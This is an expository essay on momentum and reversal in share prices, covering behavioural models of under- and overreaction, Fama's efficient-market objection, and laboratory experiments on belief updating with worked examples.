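Very low-priced shares cause another problem, because a dealer's buying and selling prices can be far apart in percentage terms. Suppose a dealer buys a share at $1.00 and sells it at $1.10, and the last trade of each month alternates between the two prices. The recorded return is +10% one month and −9.1% the next. Adding them gives a gain of 0.9%, although the share is worth no more than before. Over three years, these gains would total about 16%. De Bondt and Thaler added up monthly returns in this way, although they used monthly rather than daily data partly to limit such distortions. Conrad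 and Kaul argued in 1993 that low-priced shares produced much of the reversal.

Jegadeesh and Titman's results partly support this criticism. The momentum strategy lost 6.5% in an average January when they included shares below $5 and 2.9% when they excluded them, so these shares account for much of the January rebound among losers. Over all months, the strategy averaged about 1% a month either way. Distortions in trading prices seem, if anything, to have reduced momentum profits. When Jegadeesh and Titman waited a week between ranking shares and buying them to avoid such distortions, the monthly gain rose from 0.95% to 1.10%.

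### The factor account of reversal

Fama and Kenneth French proposed a broader measure of fair returns. Their three-factor model estimates a share's fair return from its sensitivity to the market, to the difference in returns between small and large companies, and to the difference in returns between companies whose shares are cheap and those whose shares are expensive relative to the accounting value of their assets. A company whose share price has fallen for years is usually small and cheap, so the model assigns it a high fair return. On this account, the losers' recovery is normal compensation for holding such shares.

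When Jegadeesh and Titman (1999) applied the model, the reversal was statistically significant only in the fourth and fifth years. It was also weaker after 1981, when small companies' shares stopped outperforming those of large companies. The factors therefore explain part of the reversal, but whether they rule out overreaction depends on why shares in small and cheap companies earn more. If cheap shares do well because investors were too pessimistic about them, the factor itself reflects overreaction. One way to check is to look at analysts' forecasts for expensive companies.

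The same adjustment makes momentum harder to explain. Losers were more sensitive than winners to all three factors, so under the model they should have earned more. Adjusting for this raised Jegadeesh and Titman's estimate of the momentum profit from 1.09% to 1.29% a month.

### Momentum crashes

Momentum carries a risk that doesn't show in its average returns. The average American share price fell by 40% in the six months before July 1932, then rose 43% in July and another 66% in August. The momentum strategy lost 40% in July and 68% in August, leaving about 19 cents of each dollar invested.

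The losses came from how the strategy picks shares. After a market fall, the worst performers are mostly the companies most sensitive to the market, often those close to bankruptcy. The strategy has sold these shares short, so it loses money when the market rebounds and they rise the most. This happened again in 2009, when momentum lost 36.5%, according to LeCompte's *Momentum Overview from the Discoverers*, which summarizes a later paper by Jegadeesh and Titman.

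Investors might demand a high average return for bearing the risk of a momentum crash. But in standard theories of risk, investors earn higher returns mainly for holding assets that lose money when everybody else is losing money, and the momentum crashes came in months when the market soared. Crash risk helps to explain why traders did not remove the profit quickly, but it explains less well why the profit existed.

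### Do the patterns persist?

Many published trading strategies earned less after the original sample period. McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 of them. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), about 74% of the average return remained between the end of the original sample and publication. If the strategies had mostly been lucky finds, the returns would have disappeared as soon as the original sample ended. After publication the decline was about 50%, which suggests that investors were trading on what they had read.

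Momentum persisted for a few years after researchers published it, then weakened. In a 2024 working paper, Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel built a model that predicted each month's returns using only data available at the time. The model detected momentum as early as the 1960s. After 1993 the useful signal shifted towards returns from 7 to 12 months earlier, and by 2008 momentum had largely disappeared. Long-run reversal was detectable by the early 1970s and weakened after 1985, with occasional revivals.

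*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines the returns of about 200 published strategies since the start of 2006. Its main test covers only the largest companies, which together make up 90% of the American market by value. In that test, the 17 momentum strategies earned an average of 0.01% a month and a median of 0.05%, before trading costs. The 2009 crash can't account for most of the drop from 1% a month, because a 36.5% loss spread over twenty years is only about 0.15% a month.

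Two versions of momentum that take account of the time of year still earned around 0.5% a month. Chen and Welch doubt that even these returns are real. If no strategy worked, luck alone would give the strategies' t-statistics a variance of 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it seems to reflect real differences between strategies. Scaling down the return of the better of the two momentum strategies accordingly leaves 0.05% a month.

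In *Momentum*, a review of thirty years of research, Wiest (2022) nonetheless describes momentum as robust across the world and many kinds of asset. A strategy that worked for decades and then stopped would still have a high average return over its whole history, and Chen and Welch's momentum figures cover only larger American companies. Together, these findings make momentum well established historically but a poor strategy for large American shares today.

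The longest record of reversal comes from national share indices, in which a few tiny, rarely traded companies should matter less. *The long-run reversal in the long run* (2020) used data on 71 countries from 1830 to 2019 and found that markets with high long-term returns tended to do worse afterwards. The effect was strong on average but very unstable over time, which fits how it has faded and occasionally reappeared in American shares.

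### Returns contain no measure of the news

De Bondt and Thaler ranked shares by past returns and used no information about what had happened to the companies. Suppose a share rises from £100 to £130 and, on average, such shares later fall back to £120. If news caused the entire rise, the news was worth £20 and investors overreacted by half. But if a large fund was buying the share for reasons unrelated to the news, some of the rise was temporary pressure from its buying, and investors may have judged the news correctly.

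A change in the return investors require can also look like overreaction. Suppose investors expect a share to pay £10 a year forever. If they require a return of 10%, the share is worth £100. If they then decide the business is riskier and require 12.5%, the price falls to £80, and shareholders earn 12.5% a year from then on. The share becomes a past loser with high later returns, although nobody misjudged the payments.

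Momentum is ambiguous for a different reason. Investors may underreact to news about a company's next few quarters and overreact to news about its distant future. Or traders who chase rising prices may push them too high, in which case momentum is itself a growing overreaction. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) wrote that their evidence could not distinguish between these explanations, and called it "overly simplistic" to equate persistence with underreaction and reversal with overreaction. Economists have since built several models that produce both patterns. Twenty-five years later, in UCLA Anderson Review's *After a quarter century of sprawling study*, Subrahmanyam said researchers were "still no closer to finding a discernible cause".

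Jegadeesh and Titman also looked at returns over the three days around earnings reports in the 1980s. In the first six months after the ranking, winners beat losers by over 0.7% on average around each report, which accounted for about a quarter of the strategy's gain. Between months 11 and 18, losers beat winners by a similar amount. Investors therefore seem to have expected too little from past winners at first and too much later, much as Bernard and Thomas found after earnings surprises. But these reports came out after the ranking. To test whether investors misread the news that originally made a share a winner, a researcher has to measure that news or what people believed when they heard it.

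## Three models that produce both errors, and the efficient-market reply

Share prices seemed to underreact to news over months and overreact over years. Economists who doubted efficient markets needed one theory to explain both. Calling every drift underreaction and every reversal overreaction would have explained nothing, because one of the two labels fits any outcome. In 1998 and 1999, three teams published models in which a few fixed assumptions about investors lead prices to drift first and reverse later. The teams disagreed about why this happens, and even about whether the drift is underreaction.

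### Investors who see patterns in random earnings

Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998), in *A model of investor sentiment*, assume that a company's earnings follow a random walk. Each year they rise or fall by a fixed amount, with equal probability whatever happened the year before. The price should therefore respond to each change as if it were permanent. If investors require a return of 10% a year and the company pays out all it earns, an extra £1 of earnings per share should add £10 to the share price.

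The investors in the model do not know this. They believe that earnings are always in one of two regimes. In the reverting regime a fall usually follows a rise, and in the trending regime a rise usually follows another rise. They also believe that the regime seldom changes and is more often reverting than trending. After each report they correctly apply Bayes' rule to judge which regime earnings are in. But they never consider that earnings might be random, so more data cannot correct their mistake.

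In the numerical example, investors believe the next change has a 1/3 probability of having the same sign as the last in the reverting regime, and a 3/4 probability in the trending regime. They put the yearly chance of leaving the reverting regime at 10% and of leaving the trending regime at 30%. The table covers five rises in a row after a period of mixed results. The middle column comes from the example, and the last column follows from its assumptions.

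| Rises in a row | Investors' probability of the reverting regime | Investors' probability of another rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 39% |
| 2 | 74% | 44% |
| 3 | 56% | 48% |
| 4 | 44% | 52% |
| 5 | 36% | 53% |

The true probability of another rise is 50% in every row. After one rise, investors expect the gain to disappear, so the price is too low and the next report is, on average, a pleasant surprise. After five rises, they expect more growth than they will get. Another rise then adds little to the price because they expected it, while a fall lowers it a lot.

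The authors simulated 2,000 such companies over six years. After one year of rising or falling earnings, the companies whose earnings had risen returned 3.9 percentage points more over the following year than those whose earnings had fallen. The gap was 1.3 points after two years of rises or falls, −0.7 after three and −3.1 after four. Only the signs of these gaps are informative, because the authors kept the changes in earnings small to stop simulated earnings going negative. They also chose parameters for which both errors occur, and with other parameters the model produces only underreaction or only overreaction.

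Actual earnings changes are slightly correlated from one quarter to the next, so the model's random walk is a simplification. The result requires only that investors usually expect earnings to bounce back more than they do. The two regimes are based on laboratory experiments in which people revised their beliefs too little after dull but informative evidence and saw patterns in random sequences. Those experiments did not establish how many good years it takes before investors see a trend, so the paper describes its model as motivated by the psychology, not derived from it.

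### Investors who trust their own research too much

Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam (1998), in *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions*, instead assume that investors overestimate the accuracy of their private information, such as what they learn by interviewing a company's managers or studying its accounts. Investors don't overestimate the accuracy of public news, which they did nothing to discover. They also take too much credit when they turn out to be right, so their confidence grows a lot when later public news supports their view but barely falls when it contradicts it.

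Suppose a share is usually valued at £10 and an investor's research suggests £11. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the right price is £10.50, and the investor initially sets that price. Weak public news then arrives that suggests £10.50. It matches the price, so the price should not move. But the news is above the original £10, so the investor takes it as confirming his research. In the model's simulation, confirming news raises the weight on his own research by 75%, which here lifts the price to £10.63. If the public news had suggested £9.50, the right price would have been £10.44. The investor would have cut the weight on his research by 10% and set the price at £10.41, a much smaller error.

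News that agrees with the original research distorts the price more than news that disagrees, so the price tends to keep moving in the direction of that research. In a simulation where the research was wrong, the share was, in the units of this example, worth £10 all along. The price jumped to £10.50, rose on average to about £10.74 by the sixteenth period, and then slid back towards £10 as public news accumulated.

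Momentum in this model is therefore an overreaction that is still growing. Drift after earnings reports can have the same cause, because a good report tends to agree with good private information that investors already had. The momentum depends on investors' credit-taking. If their confidence is excessive but constant, the price overshoots at once and then only corrects, producing reversal but no momentum.

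### News that spreads slowly, and traders who chase it

The other two models describe one typical investor, while Hong and Stein (1999), in *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, describe two groups whose limitations interact. Newswatchers receive small pieces of information about a company's future and value the share accordingly, but they ignore its price and so fail to infer what other newswatchers know. Momentum traders ignore the news and trade only on the latest price change.

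Suppose a share costs £100, and news that makes it worth £112 reaches a different third of the newswatchers each day. Momentum traders buy the day after each rise, which pushes the price up by half of that rise, and they sell a day later. The one-half is illustrative, whereas Hong and Stein derive the strength of these traders' response from their expected profits.

| Day | Price with newswatchers only | Price with momentum traders too |
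|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100.00 |
| 1 | £104 | £104.00 |
| 2 | £108 | £110.00 |
| 3 | £112 | £115.00 |
| 4 | £112 | £114.50 |
| 5 | £112 | £111.75 |

When only newswatchers trade, the price is too low for two days but never too high. Momentum traders speed up the rise and then push the price above £112. Buyers on day 2 make £5 a share, and buyers on day 4 lose £2.75. Late buyers could avoid the loss if they knew how old the news was, but they see only that the price rose yesterday, which could be due to news or to other people's trend-chasing.

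Underreaction therefore leads to overreaction by making it profitable to follow trends. Adding some fully rational traders does not remove the pattern, provided that they are risk-averse. The basic model covers only news that starts out scattered among different people. Everyone can read an earnings report at the same moment, so Hong and Stein need a further assumption to explain why prices drift after its release.

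### Where the predictions differ

| Model | Why prices drift | What brings the reversal | Where both should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barberis and colleagues | Underreaction to single reports | A long run of similar reports, then a disappointment | Companies with long runs of good or bad results, for reversal |
| Daniel and colleagues | Overreaction that is still growing | Enough public news to outweigh private beliefs | Small companies and those that are hard to value |
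| Hong and Stein | Underreaction, then trend-chasing | Trend-followers push the price too far | Companies whose news spreads slowly |

The models differ most on private information. In the overconfidence model, investors overreact to it, so a price move on a day without public news should later reverse more than a move on an announcement day. In the slow-news model, the market at first underreacts to scattered private information. The earnings model contains only public reports, so it yields no prediction about how reactions to private and public information differ.

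Daniel and colleagues also distinguish events that depend on whether a share is mispriced from events that do not. Managers often buy back shares when they think the price is too low. The announcement raises the price, but not by enough, because investors put too much weight on their own opinions, and the price then drifts upwards. A regulator's ruling is not evidence that the share was overpriced or underpriced beforehand, so if overconfidence is constant, the price should not drift on average after the ruling.

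### Tests that could tell them apart

Hong, Lim and Stein (2000), in *Bad News Travels Slowly*, tested the slow-news model using company size and analyst coverage, because news about small companies with few analysts should spread more slowly. Except among the very smallest companies, momentum profits fell sharply as size increased. Among companies of similar size, momentum was stronger for those with fewer analysts, and coverage mattered more for past losers than for past winners. The working-paper version links the exception for the smallest companies to a shortage of dealers willing to trade their shares.

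These results support the slow-news model, but they do not rule out overconfidence. Daniel and colleagues also expect more mispricing in small companies, where rational traders have less reason to pay the fixed cost of studying a share, and in companies where insiders know much more than outsiders. Companies that no analyst follows would often fall into one of these groups. The difference between losers and winners is more informative, because the basic versions of all three models treat good and bad news alike. One plausible explanation is that managers publicize good news themselves, while bad news may stay hidden until an analyst finds it. That explanation fits the slow-news model better than the overconfidence model.

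Other evidence favours overconfidence. Daniel and Titman found strong momentum among growth companies, whose value depends on distant and uncertain prospects, and little or none among cheap ones. Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian compared banks that issued shares voluntarily with banks that had to issue them to meet capital rules. Returns were poor after the voluntary issues and showed no drift after the forced ones, as the constant-confidence version of the model predicts. But that version cannot produce momentum. The version that can, in which investors take too much credit for being right, allows drift after events that nobody chose, so the bank result supports only part of the theory.

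Daniel and colleagues also point to Japan, where momentum is weak and a review of 23 psychological studies found essentially no tendency for people to claim undue credit for success. The match is suggestive but covers one country, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways. Daniel and colleagues predicted that momentum would also be weak in other countries where people lack this bias, and checking that prediction would be a better test.

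The earnings model clearly fails to explain why prices of fast-growing companies drift upwards after good quarterly reports. It predicts that after several years of rising profits, investors will overreact to the next good report. Barberis and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested a larger model in which investors judge a company's long-run growth separately from its current level of earnings. Investors could then be too hopeful about long-run growth while underreacting to news about current earnings.

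In the other two models, prices go too far during momentum and later reverse. This makes it hard to explain why Jegadeesh and Titman found much less reversal after 1981, when momentum was about as strong as before.

### Fama's objection

Fama questioned whether there was anything to explain. In *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1997, final version 1998), he reviewed research on long-term returns after events such as share issues. He found that apparent overreaction was about as common as apparent underreaction, and that returns after an event continued the earlier trend about as often as they reversed it, as chance would produce in an efficient market. If researchers studied 200 kinds of event and none had any lasting effect on returns, about ten would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, about five in each direction.

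He also argued that most long-term anomalies tend to disappear after reasonable changes in method. Even the choice of how to add up returns can matter. Suppose a share returns 20% in the year after an event while similar shares return 10%, and all of them return 10% a year after that. The gap after one year is 10 percentage points. After five years, £100 invested in the share has grown to about £176 and £100 in the others to about £161, so the gap is nearly 15 points. A researcher who compares the final sums could report that mispricing went on for years, while one who compares each year's returns would find nothing unusual after the first year.

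Finally, Fama demanded that any replacement for market efficiency specify what makes investors underreact to some events and overreact to others, and make predictions that data could reject. Hong and Stein quoted this challenge and accepted it as a standard for their own model.

### The replies

An equal count does not show that the errors occur at random. Suppose ten studies look at the year after good news and all find drift, while ten others look at later years and all find reversal. The count is ten each, but twenty coin tosses would produce that exact arrangement only about once in a million tries. Real studies often use the same shares and years, so this arithmetic exaggerates the case, but the counts can still be equal when the errors follow a pattern. The three models set out to explain the consistent ordering of drift and reversal.

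Daniel and colleagues replied that some of the patterns recur across countries and periods too regularly to be luck. They listed eight kinds of event, including share splits, buybacks and analysts' recommendations, after which prices kept moving in the direction of the first reaction, and only one exception, when a company's shares join an exchange. Fama could find an even split where they found mostly drift because he compared returns after an event with returns before it, while they compared later returns with the return on the day of the event.

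Fama also argued that the overconfidence model ties the direction of average returns before an event to their direction afterwards, and that the evidence does not support this. The model's authors answered that companies respond to public news as well as to mispricing. A company may raise its dividend because business has been good and because its shares are cheap, so the price could have gone either way beforehand. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the model with one fewer testable prediction.

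On method, they cited Loughran and Ritter, who argued that the techniques Fama preferred are the least able to detect mispricing. If so, an anomaly that disappears under those techniques may still be real. The disagreement matters least for the short-run evidence, where Fama made concessions. He accepted the drift after earnings announcements as an anomaly, and Hong and Stein note that he and French called momentum the "main embarrassment" for their three-factor model. Both patterns have since weakened in large American shares, as one would expect if they were real mistakes that traders learned to exploit, though they could also have weakened because the original patterns were due to chance.

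Daniel, Hirshleifer and Teoh object to the view that markets should be presumed efficient until conclusively proven otherwise. They point to theoretical work on the limits of arbitrage, the trading that profits from mispricing and so tends to remove it. A trader who bets against an overpriced share can lose a great deal if it becomes more overpriced first, and clients may withdraw their money before he is proved right. If this is common, there is no strong reason to presume that prices are correct.

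### Does a theory with both errors rule anything out?

Each model rules out some results. Returns can drift or reverse after one good earnings report, and can do either after a long run of them, so four combinations are possible. Depending on its parameters, the earnings model can produce drift after one report and reversal after many, drift in both cases, or reversal in both cases. It does not naturally produce reversal after one report and drift after many, because each further good report makes investors readier to expect another. The evidence does not show that fourth pattern, but this is weak support for the model, since its authors already knew the evidence when they built it. The model's failure with fast-growing companies is more informative, because it shows that data can contradict the model.

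The slow-news model is more clearly falsifiable. If news reaches everyone at once and they all use it, prices don't underreact, so trend-chasers have nothing to exploit and don't cause overreaction. Shares followed by many analysts should therefore show much less of both errors, and Hong and colleagues found this for momentum. The overconfidence model would be wrong if investors were underconfident, because prices would then move too little on private information and keep moving in the same direction over the long run.

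The three models together are much harder to refute. When prices rise for six months after good news, the rise can be underreaction in two of them and overreaction in the third, and returns alone seldom show which it is. Twenty years later, in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume*, Barberis (2018) judged that a few simple psychological assumptions explained a wide range of facts and led to concrete new predictions, but he was still speculating about what a unified model might look like. Subrahmanyam, a co-author of the overconfidence model, said in the same year that researchers were no closer to finding a cause for momentum.

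The models therefore only partly meet Fama's demand for a theory that predicts when each error will occur. Barberis and colleagues thought that people overreact to striking news that is weak evidence and underreact to dull news that is strong evidence. They offered the 1987 stock market crash as a possible example of overreaction, because investors reacted to other people's panic selling when there was little news about companies, and prices bounced back strongly within weeks. But they classified the crash after seeing the rebound. They wrote that a real test would have to wait for an objective way to rate how striking news is, so that researchers could predict the error before looking at prices.

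## Laboratory tests with signals of known strength

In a laboratory, the experimenter creates the news and knows how strong it is, so there is an objective rating of the kind Barberis and colleagues lacked. The classic task works like the earlier example with the red and blue bags, though some versions use decks of cards. Participants know what each bag or deck contains. The experimenter picks one at random without saying which, draws from it and asks for the probability that the draw came from, say, the red bag. Comparing the average reply with the answer from Bayes' rule shows whether people overreact or underreact.

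*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) surveys these experiments and finds that by far the most common error is underinference, which means treating a signal as weaker than it is and so adjusting beliefs too little. This seems to conflict with the overreaction that other researchers report in share prices and professional forecasts. Later experiments have looked for the conditions that produce each error.

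### How extreme the evidence is, and how much there is

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, asked people to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. Participants saw the results of some spins and stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

Each head raises the odds that the coin favours heads by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each tail lowers them by the same factor. A head and a tail cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three heads in three spins give odds of about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³), a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails give the same probability, although only 59% of those spins were heads.

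Participants were more confident after a short, lopsided series than after a longer, more mixed one that was equally good evidence. Griffin and Tversky called the proportion of heads the strength of the evidence and the number of spins its weight. (Signal strength, as defined earlier, combines the two.) They concluded that people pay too much attention to how extreme the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. People therefore tend to overreact to a few extreme observations and underreact to many moderate ones.

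People also have trouble combining pieces of evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. What is the probability that a baby who tests positive on both has it?

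Test A raises the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, multiplying them by 231. Test B raises them from 1:99 to 1:4, multiplying them by about 25. Together they give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98.3%. Common answers to questions of this kind corresponded to 14%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 76%. The 45% is the average of the two test results, so adding a positive test B to a positive test A lowers the estimate from 70% to 45%. The participants were volunteers at two universities and were not paid for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that the participants' answers are typical of the general population.

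### Neglect of the system that produces the signal

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied situations in which the source of the evidence can change. Participants saw balls drawn one at a time, starting from a red bag. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of switching permanently to a blue bag. Participants knew this chance and the mix of balls in each bag, and after each draw they stated the probability that the switch had happened.

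Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2% and 60% of the balls in each bag match the bag's colour, the probability that the switch has happened is 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and 90% of the balls match, that probability is 69%. Someone who says 40% both times has overreacted by 37 percentage points in the first setting and underreacted by 29 in the second.

Massey and Wu found a milder version of this pattern. People overreacted most in stable settings with noisy signals and underreacted most in unstable settings with clear ones. Massey and Wu called this pattern "system neglect" because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it.

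### The signal-strength rule

In the experiments that Benjamin surveyed, a single signal of the simplest kind, a draw from a container, pointed to the right container at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would overreact to weaker signals. In the 2025 published version of their paper, they report three experiments and two studies of markets.

Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people for their main experiment in 2021 through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for researchers. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. If 55% of the green deck were spades and 55% of the purple deck were diamonds, a spade meant a 55% chance that the deck was green. This percentage varied from 50.5% to 95.3%. They measured signal strength, S, as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the card multiplies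 the odds of the more likely deck, so S ranged from 0.02 to 3.00.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and people moved further for stronger cards, but not by enough. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. A power function fits the average perceived strength S′ well:

S′ = k × S^b, with k = 0.88 and b = 0.76

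A card that is 55% accurate multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so S is 0.20. S′ is then 0.88 × 0.20^0.76, or 0.26, which corresponds to an answer of 56.5%. A card that is 90% accurate multiplies the odds by nine, so S is 2.20 and S′ is 1.60, which corresponds to an answer of 83%.

| Correct answer | S | S′ | Answer implied by the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 51.1% |
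| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83% |
| 95.3% | 3.00 | 2.03 | 88% |

People overreact to signals that are less than about 64% accurate and underreact to more accurate ones. Earlier experiments mostly used signals stronger than this, which explains why they found underreaction. The overreaction to a single weak card is only one or two percentage points, but weak news arrives far more often than strong news, and the errors can make a forecast swing back and forth.

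Augenblick and colleagues argue that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much it should change their beliefs. They make a rough estimate of its strength and, knowing it is rough, adjust it towards a middling value. This raises their estimates of weak signals and lowers their estimates of strong ones. In the model, b is the share of the variation in people's estimates (on a logarithmic scale) that comes from real differences in strength. It would be 1 if the estimates were perfect, and 0 if they were useless and people reacted equally strongly to all news. A value of 0.76 means errors account for about a quarter of the variation.

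Under the model, people with less precise estimates should show the pattern more strongly. The pattern was stronger among participants who gave more erratic answers, among those who scored worse on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds. When a card carried no information, 96% of participants correctly answered exactly 50%, so the overreaction to weak cards does not seem to come from a reluctance to leave an answer unchanged.

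In a 2024 follow-up with 500 participants, the starting probability of the green deck was a half, a third or a quarter. The pattern was similar, with b at 0.61 and the switch at an accuracy of 68%. Participants also gave the starting probability slightly too little weight, but correcting for this barely changed the result.

In another part of the main experiment, participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky would have predicted. The shortfall was about the same at every strength, so neglecting the amount of evidence is a separate error from the one the function describes. In another test, participants could buy cards before guessing, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

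The explanation applies only to news that people notice and whose direction they understand. Someone who can't tell whether news is good or bad should lean towards not reacting, which usually produces underreaction.

### Basketball, bets and share-index options

Tests with cards and percentages resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. Each fan read about an imaginary game, learned a team's chance of winning, and revised it after each made or missed shot. The researchers used a calculator based on past games to determine the correct revisions. A basket is weak evidence early in a game and strong evidence near the end. Fans reacted to first-quarter events about 1.6 times as strongly as the calculator implied, and to fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds as strongly.

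The fitted values for basketball were k = 0.40 and b = 0.41, which put the switch at a strength of about 0.21, compared with 0.58 for the cards. A signal of strength 0.4 therefore produces overreaction in the card task and underreaction in the basketball task. The 64% figure comes from one card game and is not a universal threshold. The more general finding is that people overreact more, or underreact less, to the weaker of two signals in the same setting.

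In real markets nobody knows the correct probability or the strength of each piece of news, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome is known as a stand-in for signal strength. News is usually more informative closer to the outcome. In their simulated example, one of two equal teams scores in each of 27 periods. The first score raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. If the teams are level before the last period, the last score raises it from 50% to 100%.

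If prices reflect correct probabilities, belief movement should equal uncertainty reduction on average at every stage. Augenblick and colleagues tested this using bets on about 260,000 matches in five sports from 2006 to 2014, dividing each match into 24 time windows. In all five sports, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early in the match and fell short of it later, although in ice hockey the gap closed in the final period. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came among the fans.

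They also regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction across the 24 windows. Correct updating would give a constant of zero and a slope of 1. The constants were all positive, and typically about equal to the movement added if the probability rose three points and then fell back in each window. The slopes ranged from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in ice hockey.

The other market was for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A trader can combine options into a bet that pays $1 if the index ends within a given range on a given date, and the price of that bet implies a probability. Augenblick and colleagues used prices for 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. Far from expiry, the implied probabilities moved back and forth from day to day although uncertainty hardly fell. From about ten trading days before expiry, they moved less than uncertainty fell. The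 slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk.

The market evidence is less direct than the experiments. Movement can exceed uncertainty reduction for other reasons, such as neglect of the starting probability, and time to resolution may be related to more than the strength of the news. But it would be a coincidence if some other cause produced the same change from overreaction to underreaction in five sports, an options market and controlled experiments.

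Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the rule could also explain the pattern in share prices after earnings reports. A report is strong news about a company's next few quarters, so investors would underreact to it. They would overreact to a run of good reports, because even a run is weak evidence about the distant future. Augenblick and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for this explanation, which is close to the one Barberis and colleagues offered.

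### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

In card experiments, people infer something hidden, whereas investors and economists mostly forecast outcomes. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) had participants do both, using results from an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. Participants underreacted to the results when judging whether the firm was good, but overreacted to the same information when forecasting future results.

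Suppose good firms make an average profit of £110 a month and bad firms £90, and one firm's result this month makes it 70% likely to be good. The right forecast for its profit next month is 0.7 × £110 + 0.3 × £90, or £104. Someone who puts the probability at 60% has underreacted, and should forecast £102 to be consistent. But they might forecast £110, which is an overreaction, perhaps because this month's profit was high and they expect next month's to be similar. Fan, Liang and Peng attribute most of the inconsistency to people using different shortcuts to judge probabilities and to make forecasts.

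This could explain much of the difference between card experiments, where underreaction is common, and surveys of forecasters, where overreaction often appears. It doesn't explain all of the evidence, because the betting and options prices were forecasts of outcomes and still showed underreaction near the end.

### Attention to some features and not others

The classic task is unusually simple because it has only two possible answers. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose that in more complex situations people first narrow their attention to the possibilities that best fit the news, and then weigh the news imprecisely. Suppose there are five equally likely bags, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% red balls, and someone draws a red ball from one of them. The probability that the bag is the reddest one rises from 20% to 36%. A person who considers only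 the two reddest bags would put it at 56%. The paper's experiments support the model's predictions of overreaction when the situation is complex or the signal noisy, and underreaction when the situation is simple and the signal precise.

The strength of news can also depend on several features, and people may be insensitive to more than one of them. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that insensitivity to only one feature produces the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found, while insensitivity to several can cause overreaction to both weak and strong signals.

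*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, a 2025 presentation of research by Bastianello and Imas, describes an experiment in which participants forecast a firm's profits after a surprise. How much they should have revised their forecasts depended on the size of the surprise and on its persistence, the share that carries over to the next month. Bastianello and Imas estimated that participants gave the firm's true persistence a weight of 0.4 and a default value of 0.9 a weight of 0.6. The forecasting question seemed to bring this default to mind.

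Suppose the true persistence is 0.1. Participants would act as if it were 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.58. After a £100 surprise they would raise next month's forecast by £58 instead of the correct £10, and after a £200 surprise by £116 instead of £20. Their overreaction would grow from £48 to £96, so the stronger signal would produce the larger error. These figures leave out participants' smaller error about the size of the surprise and any information it gives about the firm's long-run average.

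Persistence also has opposite effects on inference and forecasting. If profits are persistent, this month's surprise is a good guide to next month's profit but a poor guide to whether the firm is good in the long run, because one piece of luck can affect many months. When Bastianello and Imas used extra questions to draw participants' attention to persistence, participants took more account of it but became less sensitive to the size of the surprise. One would expect this if attention is limited, and it means that correcting one error can make another worse.

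The signal-strength rule is therefore hard to apply to news whose strength depends on several factors, because a researcher would need to know which factors people notice and what they assume about the others.

### Stakes, trust and who takes part

The rewards in these experiments were small. In the main card experiment, five of the 500 participants won a bonus averaging $82, or about 82 cents per participant. People might take more care with larger sums, but Gneezy and co-authors reported in 2023 that mistakes in updating beliefs persist at very high stakes, and Augenblick and colleagues found their pattern in markets where people risk real money.

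Participants in artificial tasks may also not believe what the experimenter tells them. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that some apparent errors could come from people who apply Bayes' rule correctly but do not fully trust the stated odds. Suppose someone is told that a card is 90% accurate, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The right answer for that person is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, close to the 83% that the fitted function gives.

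This kind of doubt can't explain overreaction to weak cards, because it would lower a 55% answer to 54%. If the person instead suspects that the cards are 70% accurate, the answers become 58% for the weak card and 86% for the strong one, which reproduces both errors. Noor and Yang mention an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the information they received. Distrust could therefore explain some of the errors measured in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the right reaction to news may also depend on how much people should trust the source.

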